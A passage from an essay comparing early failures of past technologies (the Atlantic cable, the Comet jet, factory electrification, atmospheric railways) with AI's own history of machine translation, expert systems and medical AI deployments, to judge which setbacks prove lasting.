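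The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, was a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, and he set out to refute Thomson. Hunt (1996), in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, describes the test that Whitehouse thought decisive. Thomson's theory predicted that doubling a cable from 500 miles to just over 1,000 would cut the number of signals it could carry in a given time from 350 to fewer than 90, but Whitehouse counted 270. Thomson replied that Whitehouse's unsteady batteries and heavy receiving instruments would produce this kind of departure from the theory. But he also came to think that an ordinary cable could carry signals at a profitable rate, and by January 1857 he was saying publicly that he had no objections left.

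The ships finished laying the cable on 5 August 1858, after several failed attempts. Whitehouse's assistant in Newfoundland, who used only Whitehouse's receivers, needed more than 16 hours to take down a 99-word message from Queen Victoria to President Buchanan. When the Newfoundland station sent the message back, the staff in Ireland read it in 67 minutes on a far more sensitive instrument that Thomson had invented. The cable and the message were the same, so much of the delay probably came from the receiving equipment.

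The cable was also deteriorating. Hasty manufacture and rough handling had left small faults in the insulation, and according to Hunt, Whitehouse made them worse by sending huge pulses of current from induction coils five feet long. The company dismissed him on 17 August, and within a few weeks the cable stopped working. Most accounts have treated the high voltage as the main cause, but History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, a historical website, reports that recent research has found several contributing causes outside Whitehouse's control.

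At the time, the failure looked like evidence against ocean telegraphy in general. A cable through the Red Sea, backed by the British government, failed soon afterwards. By April 1861 engineers had laid 11,364 miles of submarine cable, but little more than 3,000 miles of it worked.

The government and the company set up a joint committee to investigate. It concluded that the failures came from "causes which might have been guarded against" by adequate research, according to PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*. It also predicted that a well-insulated cable, made carefully and tested underwater throughout its manufacture, would last for many years. According to *Redeeming Failure* (2020), a history of the inquiry, the committee's report became the authoritative guide to British cable practice, and precise, standardised measurement replaced Whitehouse's private methods. The cable that went into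 service in July 1866 had nearly three times as much copper per mile as the 1858 cable and about 50% more insulation. It carried around eight words a minute, roughly 80 times the 1858 rate, and there has been a cable connection across the Atlantic ever since.

The committee was right that the failure could be corrected, but the people who said so also had much to gain from that conclusion. The company had chosen four of the eight committee members. Hunt argues that Whitehouse deserved much of the blame but was also a convenient scapegoat, because blaming him protected Field, the manufacturers and the industry's reputation. Some of the harshest critics had interests too. Window's *The Atlantic and South Atlantic Telegraphs* attacked the 1858 cable in 1859 while promoting a rival route, and engineers later adopted many of the improvements he suggested. A sceptical investor in 1861 had good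 reason to discount everyone's general opinions about the future of cables. The committee's list of specific faults and remedies was more useful, because engineers could test the remedies by making another cable.

### The Comet airliner

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes the court of inquiry as concluding that either severe gusts or the pilot's handling had overstressed the aircraft.

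In January 1954 another Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped its Comet flights, engineers reinforced about 60 parts that they thought might be at fault, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The authorities then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

To find the cause, salvage crews had raised 70% of the Elba wreckage by the end of August 1954, using underwater television cameras for the first time, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Investigators also put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its internal pressure to imitate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue. Each time the cabin was pressurized, the load opened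 tiny cracks a little further at the corners of windows and other openings. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, about a tenth of the number its designers expected.

De Havilland knew about fatigue and tested for it. doc.surf's *de Havilland Comet* says that before the aircraft entered service, the company put the forward fuselage through more than 16,000 pressure cycles, equivalent to about 40,000 flying hours. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section far beyond its normal pressure to check its strength. This had stretched the metal slightly at the points of highest stress and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in ordinary Comets, so the test section outlasted them.

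De Havilland used thicker skin and redesigned the openings, and the Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the Comet 4, too late to regain its lead. Boeing's 707 entered service the same year and sold far better, and de Havilland built only 114 Comets of all types. Jet travel recovered completely from the accidents even though the Comet did not. A company that bought a failed AI product might likewise be right to abandon it even if the technology behind it later succeeds.

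### The electrification of factories

Factory electrification is the usual example of a technology that worked early but took decades to bring large benefits. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to the machines. The machines had to stand close to the shafts, and all the shafts and belts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use.

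At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. According to Buteau's summary of this history, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories then no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings in which managers arranged the machines to suit the flow of materials.

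In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. David attributed much of the delay to owners who had usable buildings designed for steam and no good financial reason to tear them down. The price of electricity also had to fall, so slow reorganisation explains only part of the delay even in this case.

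New technologies therefore run into early trouble for very different reasons. The cable and the Comet had physical defects, which engineers fixed by changing the design once investigators had found them. Training telegraph clerks or reorganising airlines would not have stopped insulation from leaking or metal from cracking. The electric motors generally did what their makers claimed, but owners had to change their factories to make full use of them.

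So electrification is a good comparison for a company whose AI system works as intended but makes no difference to profits, perhaps because employees finish a report in an hour and it then waits a week for approval. It is a poor one for an AI system that gives wrong answers. The New York chatbot's answer about tips was more like a faulty cable than a good motor in a badly arranged factory.

In *COMPUTER AND DYNAMO*, a longer version of the argument, David stressed that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent, meaning that their course depends on earlier choices and could have gone differently, and he did not treat his example as a law of history.

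### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turns the idea behind David's example into a model of how productivity appears to fall before it rises. Productivity is output divided by inputs. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing, it has to design new procedures, retrain people and reorganise its work. These investments use labour and money, but accountants mostly don't record the results as output because nobody sells them, so measured productivity falls. Later, the investments help the firm produce more, but accountants don't record them as inputs either, so measured productivity rises by more than it should. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

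This example uses invented numbers for a factory with 100 workers:

| | Goods produced | Value of new procedures | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| While 10 workers design procedures | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| After all 100 return to production | 115 | 0 | 1.15 |

In the middle row, the workers produced goods and procedures worth 100 in total, so they were no less productive than before. The apparent fall of 10% comes entirely from leaving out the procedures. In the last row, some of the extra 15 units are a return on the procedures that the workers designed earlier, so the new technology accounts for only part of the gain.

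The example assumes that the new procedures are worth the 10 workers' time. If they aren't, measured productivity still falls by the same amount, so a manager looking only at the dip cannot tell whether the company is making a good investment or a bad one.

### Industrial AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual firms and plants. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, which 68% of sampled plants answered. The average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The survey asked whether managers used AI in six functions, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies such as machine vision. The team also used a panel of roughly 55,000 manufacturing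 firms to compare firms with their own earlier results. The panel covered AI use in 2017 and performance from 2012 to 2017.

About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021. McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it used and compared the index with total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 1.33% lower productivity.

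Such a comparison can be misleading if plants that adopt AI differ from the rest in other ways. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a plant adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its performance. Theirs was based on whether a lack of AI skills at the plant had held back adoption. This method gave a productivity loss of about 44%. They do not regard that as the loss a typical adopter should expect, because it applies only to plants whose decision depended on those skills. The estimate also depends on AI skills affecting productivity only through the use of AI. This is open to doubt, since plants with such skills may differ from other plants in many ways.

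Later results were better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%.

McElheran and colleagues think the early productivity losses were real and not just a result of how accountants measure investment. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers in the short term, which suggests that managers were disrupting and rebuilding production. Older plants, which had more established routines to lose than young ones, saw the largest losses. Many gave up structured management practices that had served them well, such as regular reviews of performance figures, which accounts for roughly half of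 the older plants' productivity loss.

The difference between old and young plants is the study's best evidence that the losses had a cause outside the AI systems. If the systems had simply been inaccurate, there would be no obvious reason for old plants to lose so much more. But the survey did not record how accurate the systems were, so it can't rule out that bad predictions caused some of the losses. Older plants might also have had older machinery that supplied worse data.

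The study also does not show that each plant that lost productivity later recovered it. McElheran and colleagues do not know what year each plant adopted AI, and they cannot identify when the returns became positive. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* calls the decline "temporary", which fairly describes the average pattern but not necessarily any particular plant. The firms that grew may also have been more ambitious to begin with. They do not seem to have started out more efficient, since *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

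The AI in these surveys was mostly predictive software from before the spread of large language models. The results provide evidence about how factories adjust to new technology in general, but very little evidence about whether the weaknesses of today's models will last. The growth results also cover only businesses that survived, and those that closed may have had the worst experience with AI.

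### Technologies that never recovered

Historical examples are also subject to survivorship bias, because people looking for technologies that failed early and later succeeded usually start with famous successes. Suppose 100 new technologies fail seriously early on, and 20 of them eventually recover. If people remember all 20 recoveries but only five of the 80 lasting failures, recoveries will make up 80% of the cases they know about (20 of 25), even though the true recovery rate is 20%.

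The atmospheric railway is one of the forgotten failures. Its trains had no locomotive. Pumping stations sucked the air out of a pipe between the rails, and outside air pressure pushed a piston along the pipe, pulling the train with it. An arm connected the piston to the train through a slot in the top of the pipe, and a greased leather flap had to reseal the slot after each train passed.

The system worked on a short test track in London and, from 1844, on a line of less than two miles in Ireland. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel then chose it for the South Devon Railway, which began running atmospheric trains out of Exeter in September 1847. The leather leaked and deteriorated, and the pumping engines cost much more to run than Brunel had expected. The company replaced the system with ordinary locomotives after a year. Better materials might eventually have produced a good seal, but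 steam locomotives were improving quickly, so railway companies had little reason to pay for the research.

The passenger airship *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles between 1928 and 1937 without killing a passenger. But the British airship R101 crashed in France in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36. The *Hindenburg* was filled with hydrogen because the United States controlled the supply of helium, which does not burn, and would not export it to Germany. By 1939 aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic much faster than airships, and large passenger airships never returned.

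A technology with a curable defect can still disappear because nobody pays to fix it. Engineers could identify the defects in the atmospheric railway and the airship and imagine remedies, as they could after the Atlantic cable failed. But those two technologies had rivals that were getting better at the same job, while the alternative to the cable was a letter sent by ship, which could take weeks in bad weather. Even so, Field could not raise enough money for another attempt at the cable until 1864.

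For AI, the rival might be a person, ordinary software or a different kind of AI. A city could reasonably prefer curated chatbots like those in Los Angeles even if it expected language models to improve. So an abandoned AI project isn't necessarily evidence of a lasting limit. The later success of cables and jets also doesn't show that a particular AI method will overcome its difficulties, because people know about those successes only in hindsight.

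### The hype cycle

Since 1995, the consultancy Gartner has used a curve called the "hype cycle" to describe how technologies move from early excitement to routine use. Expectations rise to a peak after a technology first attracts attention, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They rise more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". Each year Gartner places a selection of new technologies on the curve. It can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before the plateau, but the curve itself shows only a path to success.

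A manager who believes in Gartner's hype cycle may take a wave of failed AI projects as a sign that recovery is next. Researchers have checked whether technologies follow the curve, partly by comparing Gartner's charts from different years. *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) found inconsistencies in how technologies moved from chart to chart. It also pointed out that the curve combines public enthusiasm, which rises and falls, with technical maturity, which grows gradually. Enthusiasm can collapse while engineers make steady progress, and it can recover without any technical progress.

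In *The Hype Cycle Model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the full hype cycle in Gartner's own records and again found that the records did not fit the model well. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that every technology goes through all of them in order.

Michael Mullany made a less formal check in his 2016 article *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's charts of emerging technology, he could find only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had identified early and that then moved through the cycle roughly as predicted. Over 50 appeared on only one year's chart, and some important technologies never appeared.

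Disappearing from a Gartner chart doesn't prove that a technology died, since Gartner sometimes renames a technology, merges it with another or loses interest in it. Gartner also chooses which technologies to include, so the charts are not a random sample and can't be used to calculate a survival rate. But these studies do undermine the inference that a disappointing technology will recover, since a technology in the trough may stay there until people forget about it, even though it may also be about to become useful.

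### Judging a technology before the outcome is known

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argue that historians should explain the success and failure of technologies by the same kinds of cause. Historians often say that a machine succeeded because it worked, but look for prejudice or bad management when one failed. Pinch and Bijker object that historians also have to explain why a machine counted as working, because different groups may disagree about what it is supposed to do.

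One example is the air-filled bicycle tyre, which its inventor designed to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre looked ridiculous. They changed their minds when riders with air tyres began winning races, which showed that the tyre also made bicycles faster.

Their approach has limits, since the metal around a Comet's windows would have cracked whatever passengers and engineers thought of the aircraft. But the rule is useful for judging AI projects. If a vendor credits the model for every success and blames the customer for every failure, no project can count against the model. A critic who credits the customer for every success and blames the model for every failure can't learn anything from a success. An investigator who finds that a success depended on clean data and patient staff should ask whether their absence could explain a failure. An investigator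 who blames a failure on the model should ask what the same model contributed to other projects.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1988) distinguishes experiments from demonstrations in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. Experimenters don't know what will happen and may argue for years over what a result means, whereas demonstrators want to convince an audience and have usually practised until they know the outcome. In 1984 Britain's electricity authority crashed an unmanned train at 100 miles an hour into a container for used nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The container survived, and the authority presented this as proof that the containers were safe. Critics replied that a different kind of accident might do more damage. Collins argues that the crash displayed what the engineers already expected, so viewers who treated it as an open test learned less than they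 thought.

A public failure can mislead people just as easily. Later in 1984, American government agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner to show that a new fuel additive could prevent large fires. The plane burst into flames on camera, and many viewers concluded that the idea had failed. Supporters of the additive replied that the plane had hit the ground at the wrong angle and that ordinary fuel would have burned for longer. Viewers couldn't tell from the film alone whether these were sound objections or excuses. People who watch a video of an AI agent making an absurd mistake, like those who watch a polished product demonstration, don't know how many attempts came before it or which conditions affected the result.

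Even an honest test is only a substitute for real use. In *"Testing—One, Two, Three ... Testing!"* (1993), Pinch argues that anyone who uses a test to predict how a technology will perform has to judge that the test is similar enough to real use. The test result cannot justify that judgement, because somebody has to decide which differences matter. Whitehouse and Thomson accepted the same measurements but disagreed about whether several separately insulated wires could stand in for one thick wire. De Havilland's engineers thought that a fuselage section they had already overloaded could stand in for a new one, and they did not learn that the difference mattered until people had died.

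*When the Chick Hits the Fan* (Downer 2007) shows how hard it is to make a test more realistic. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to prove that a jet engine can withstand hitting birds, so engineers fire dead birds into running engines. They have disagreed about the number, weight and speed of the birds. Real flocks vary in all these respects, but if every test varied as much, nobody could compare one engine with another. Designers of AI tests face the same choice. A fixed set of questions gives every model the same test but leaves out the unwritten rules and odd requests of a real office. A month of work in that office would include them, but nobody could repeat the same month with the next model.

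## What became of earlier AI failures

AI's own record is more relevant than that of telegraph cables and factory motors, which resemble AI only loosely. Parts of the AI record are old enough that we can check what became of the tasks earlier systems failed at and whether people explained those failures correctly at the time.

### The box in the pen

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English. Hutchins describes it in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* as a small experiment, with 250 words and six grammar rules, that nevertheless raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation supported machine translation research for about a decade.

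The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and came to think that its goal was unattainable. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made the case with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds the toy box he was looking for. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers automatically choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. No translation program had that knowledge, since dictionaries and grammars don't list the sizes of things.

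Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this was true only of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the surrounding words. A program might learn to choose the writing pen whenever an inkstand is nearby, but it would then get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

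When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

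Bar-Hillel also warned against reading too much into partial success. He gave the example of a 20-word Russian sentence in which seven or eight words have only one possible English translation and the others have more. He estimated that these allow a few tens of thousands of combinations. A program that settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts the number to 3⁴, or 81, which makes the job look almost finished. But he thought the last fifth of such work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few per cent would stay out of reach whatever anyone did.

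Bar-Hillel accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific papers, but as long as they sometimes occurred, a human editor would have to check the output. He argued that research groups were neglecting useful systems that relied on human editors while they waited for full automation. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) described a small but growing minority who thought the field had reached an impasse and would probably not get out of it without "a radical change in the whole approach".

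### The ALPAC report

The agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody was about to. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors to produce useful translations, and these cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones.

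The committee had evidence on quality too. The American Institutes for Research had compared how well people understood Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output and in machine output that an editor had corrected. The figures below compare each machine version with the human translation:

| | Readers' accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
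| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Some of the problems came from outside the translation programs. The Air Force's translation service took 109 days to process an average document, largely because documents waited in queues for editing and production. There was also little unmet demand for translation, and ALPAC dismissed the idea of meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". The government's employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

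But the output had faults that better office management could not have fixed. ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". A biology glossary would have prevented these mistakes, but Bar-Hillel had pointed out that a glossary that always gives a word its usual scientific meaning will mistranslate it on the rare occasions when the author means something else. The result will be fluent, so the editor will have no reason to suspect it.

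The committee also reprinted some of the sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal." They are easier to read than anything the four systems produced ten years later, because the people who ran the demonstration used simple or selected text, while the later systems had to translate a real article. Anyone who compared the outputs without knowing this would conclude that machine translation had got worse.

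The next impressive demonstration after ALPAC's warning about small models of language was SHRDLU, a program that answered typed questions about toy blocks on a simulated table. Terry Winograd wrote it in 1971 as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, researchers hoped to extend its techniques to ordinary language but never managed to. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that the program was never robust even when the subject was blocks.

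ALPAC thought a sudden success in machine translation was "very unlikely" but said nobody could rule one out, despite its reputation for having declared machine translation impossible. The committee quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was sure that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day. Yngve thought the work had hit a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well, and he said nobody knew how soon researchers would learn what they needed to know. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into language and computers.

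One ALPAC member, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and had already sided with the critics. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed the popularity of full automation on "overzealous propagandists" and the wishful thinking of potential users. The agreement between ALPAC and Bar-Hillel is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, though the reading tests are no less informative.

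When Nelson (1967) reported on the findings in *Science*, only a few American projects were left, including groups at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic argues on its blog that people exaggerate the committee's influence, since some American research continued after 1966.

### How machine translation recovered

Rule-based translation did find uses. From the late 1970s a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French, a job with a small vocabulary and few surprises. General translation improved only when researchers changed the method. In the late 1980s a group at IBM replaced rules with statistics. They had a computer use millions of sentences from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each word was to correspond to another. In 2006 Google launched a free translation service based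 on similar statistics. Ten years later it began switching to neural networks, which learn from examples to translate whole sentences at once.

Bar-Hillel was right about what the programs of 1960 lacked, and right that more dictionaries and grammar would not supply it. In the terms used for failed deployments, world knowledge was a lasting limit of that method. He was wrong to say that no "imaginable" program could choose the right pen. A large language model that has trained on enough text picks up a good deal about which objects fit inside which others, so it has something like the encyclopedia without anyone having compiled it. Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words returned as well, in systems that also had knowledge to apply to them. (The original sentence is no longer much use as a test, because so many textbooks discuss it that models will have met it in training.)

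Recognising the limit did not help Bar-Hillel see the way past it. His longer survey of the same year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), has a section criticising "the Overestimation of Statistics". He may have been justified, given how little text computers could then store, but the radical change eventually came from statistics.

His strictest standard was a machine translation as good as a qualified translator's, with no human editing. Translation agencies still employ people to check texts where a mistake would be expensive, so the critics are still right about some kinds of document. But for someone who only wants the gist of a foreign web page, the problem that the systems of the 1960s couldn't solve has been solved.

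### Expert systems

In the next wave of commercial AI, developers tried to supply the missing knowledge by hand. They built expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and use a program to apply those rules to particular cases. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules and tried them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they found the rule responsible and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and the approach's chief promoter, claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a capable professional.

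Nearly every article on the subject cited XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into instructions for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives a typical estimate of total investment in expert systems as about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

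By the early 1990s many of the companies selling the technology had failed or reorganised, and a market that analysts had expected to reach $4 billion was about a tenth of that size. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, five years later, most had fallen into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

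Gill found that the short-lived systems fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from building it to maintaining it, or priorities changed. He did not find that the systems had generally missed their technical or economic targets. In a second study, *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), Gill linked long-term use to how a system had changed its users' work. The pattern of use fitted research on job design, which suggests that people are more willing to keep using a tool if it gives them more control or makes their work less routine.

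Most histories of the period give another explanation, which is that the systems were brittle. A rule-based program could be reliable on cases its programmers had foreseen but useless on slightly different ones. Senator adds that expert systems had no common sense, did not learn, coped badly with incomplete information and cost a lot to maintain. He also thinks many of them did too small a part of the job to matter. Even a program that diagnosed illnesses perfectly would have saved doctors little work, because diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's day.

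These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Every system in Gill's study came from a catalogue of commercial applications, so the study mostly excluded projects that were too brittle to leave the laboratory. Companies may have been unable to build some systems because of brittleness, and may then have lost some of the systems they did build because of how they managed them.

Some of Gill's managerial reasons also have technical roots. A system that can't learn needs somebody to rewrite its rules whenever the products or regulations change, so losing its developers matters a great deal. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) had cautioned in *Expert Systems* that the style of programming behind the early systems suited small bodies of knowledge that seldom needed changing. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and a manager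 who cancelled such a system might sincerely report that the problem was staffing. A human specialist keeps up with the products even after the person who trained her resigns. By the newcomer test, part of what Gill counted as bad management was the systems' inability to learn on the job.

Closer histories of single systems show how tangled the causes were. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight systems from the late 1980s that they had helped to develop at Nokia's research centre. Four of them ended up in very different ways:

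- **DXCON** worked out the equipment for telephone exchanges. Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries and stopped when that business became less important.
- **CabCon** designed cables, but its rules could not produce enough different designs. It also had no graphical interface, so engineers struggled to correct what it proposed. It never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use.
- **RFT** was supposed to pass experienced engineers' design rules for radio circuits on to beginners. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date proved extremely difficult. The drawing interface outlived the rules.
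- **Nokia Planner** could schedule a project automatically. Most users preferred to move the tasks around themselves.

DXCON fits Gill's explanation and CabCon fits the other one. RFT is hard to count as a survivor or a failure, because the product was still in use more than a decade later but without the part meant to replace expertise. The eight were also the centre's most influential and widely used applications, so they provide little evidence of how often such projects failed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* has the same limitation, because it found its 440 systems in use through published records, and companies tend to publish their successes.

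Some of the technology survived. Database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products, where few customers would have thought of it as AI. But Senator names four leading specialist firms, none of which still exists.

The largest project to persist with hand-written knowledge was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s. He wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. Bar-Hillel had thought a similar encyclopedia absurd. Cyc has since grown to about 30 million rules without achieving what Lenat hoped, perhaps because no single consistent body of such knowledge is possible. The machine-learning systems that revived AI in the 2010s learned from data instead of hand-written rules.

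### Eye screening in Thailand

Two more recent failures, both in medicine, had much shorter histories. Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. In tests, the model was about as accurate as a specialist. Thailand had far too few specialists for its millions of diabetic patients, who often waited weeks for a result. The system was supposed to provide one within minutes.

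Emma Beede and colleagues, most of them from Google, studied how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used Google's AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, and published the results in 2020. During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as unfit to grade. Some clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly, which spoiled the photographs. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and lengthened the queues. Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if nothing was wrong, and the trip could mean missing a day's work.

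Most but not all of this was external to the model. Nurses complained that the system rejected photographs they could read. A specialist in the clinic would presumably have graded some of those photographs, so the system failed part of the newcomer test. The developers had set it to refuse doubtful images, a sensible precaution in medicine, but they had not foreseen how many a busy clinic would produce. They later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs before anyone sent the patient away.

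In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a prospective trial with more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists reading the same images, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. The trial began in December 2018 and overlapped with the fieldwork by Beede's team, so the model was already accurate in Thai clinics while those clinics were struggling to use it. This is unusually direct evidence that the main obstacles were something other than the model's accuracy.

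In October 2024 Google announced that partner companies in Thailand and India planned to provide six million free screenings over the next ten years. It said the model had already supported about 600,000 screenings worldwide. These are Google's own figures, but the technology clearly stayed in use after its early problems.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis failed in a different way. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who had it.

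Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the tool as a hospital should before using it. Tuning can mean changing the score at which the alarm goes off, and a lower threshold would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. However, Wong's team calculated a measure that changing the threshold cannot affect. It is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect tool would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63 in Michigan.

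The weakness was therefore in the predictions. Even a hospital with excellent staff and a fast network would have had scores that barely separated the patients who needed help from those who didn't. This was partly because the input described earlier recorded antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed. A 2024 study from Michigan counted only the scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, which is one of the first signs that the doctor suspects an infection. The tool did about as well as chance on those scores.

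In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before relying on it. Both changes keep the same general method, so the original fault could prove temporary. The release alone is not evidence of that, because Epic also reported good results for the first version, and only outside tests in working hospitals exposed the problem.

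### What a verdict on a method is worth

The critics of early machine translation and of expert systems were right about the methods they criticized. An agency that kept paying for bigger dictionaries after 1966, or a company that kept adding rules after 1990, would not have got what it wanted however long it waited. The conclusion that computers would never translate well, or never match a specialist, also assumed that nobody would find a different method, and the failures gave no evidence for that. Bar-Hillel allowed for another method when he wrote of a "radical change in the whole approach", though he sometimes wrote as if none could exist.

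For the people who had paid for the failed systems, the later success made little difference. It took 46 years to get from the box in the pen to Google's translation service, and about 20 from the collapse of expert systems to the revival of AI in the 2010s. The eye-screening system needed a few years. What distinguishes the short wait is that people in the clinics could name the remedies at once, such as a darker room, a better connection or a second look at rejected photographs. The committee that investigated the Atlantic cable could do the same. Yngve, who was as hopeful about translation as anyone ALPAC consulted, could only say that some necessary knowledge was missing. When the defenders of a failed system can't say what would fix it, they may still be right that something will, but nobody should plan on seeing it soon. (Four cases are too few to make this a rule, and people remember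 them partly because something came of the technology later.)

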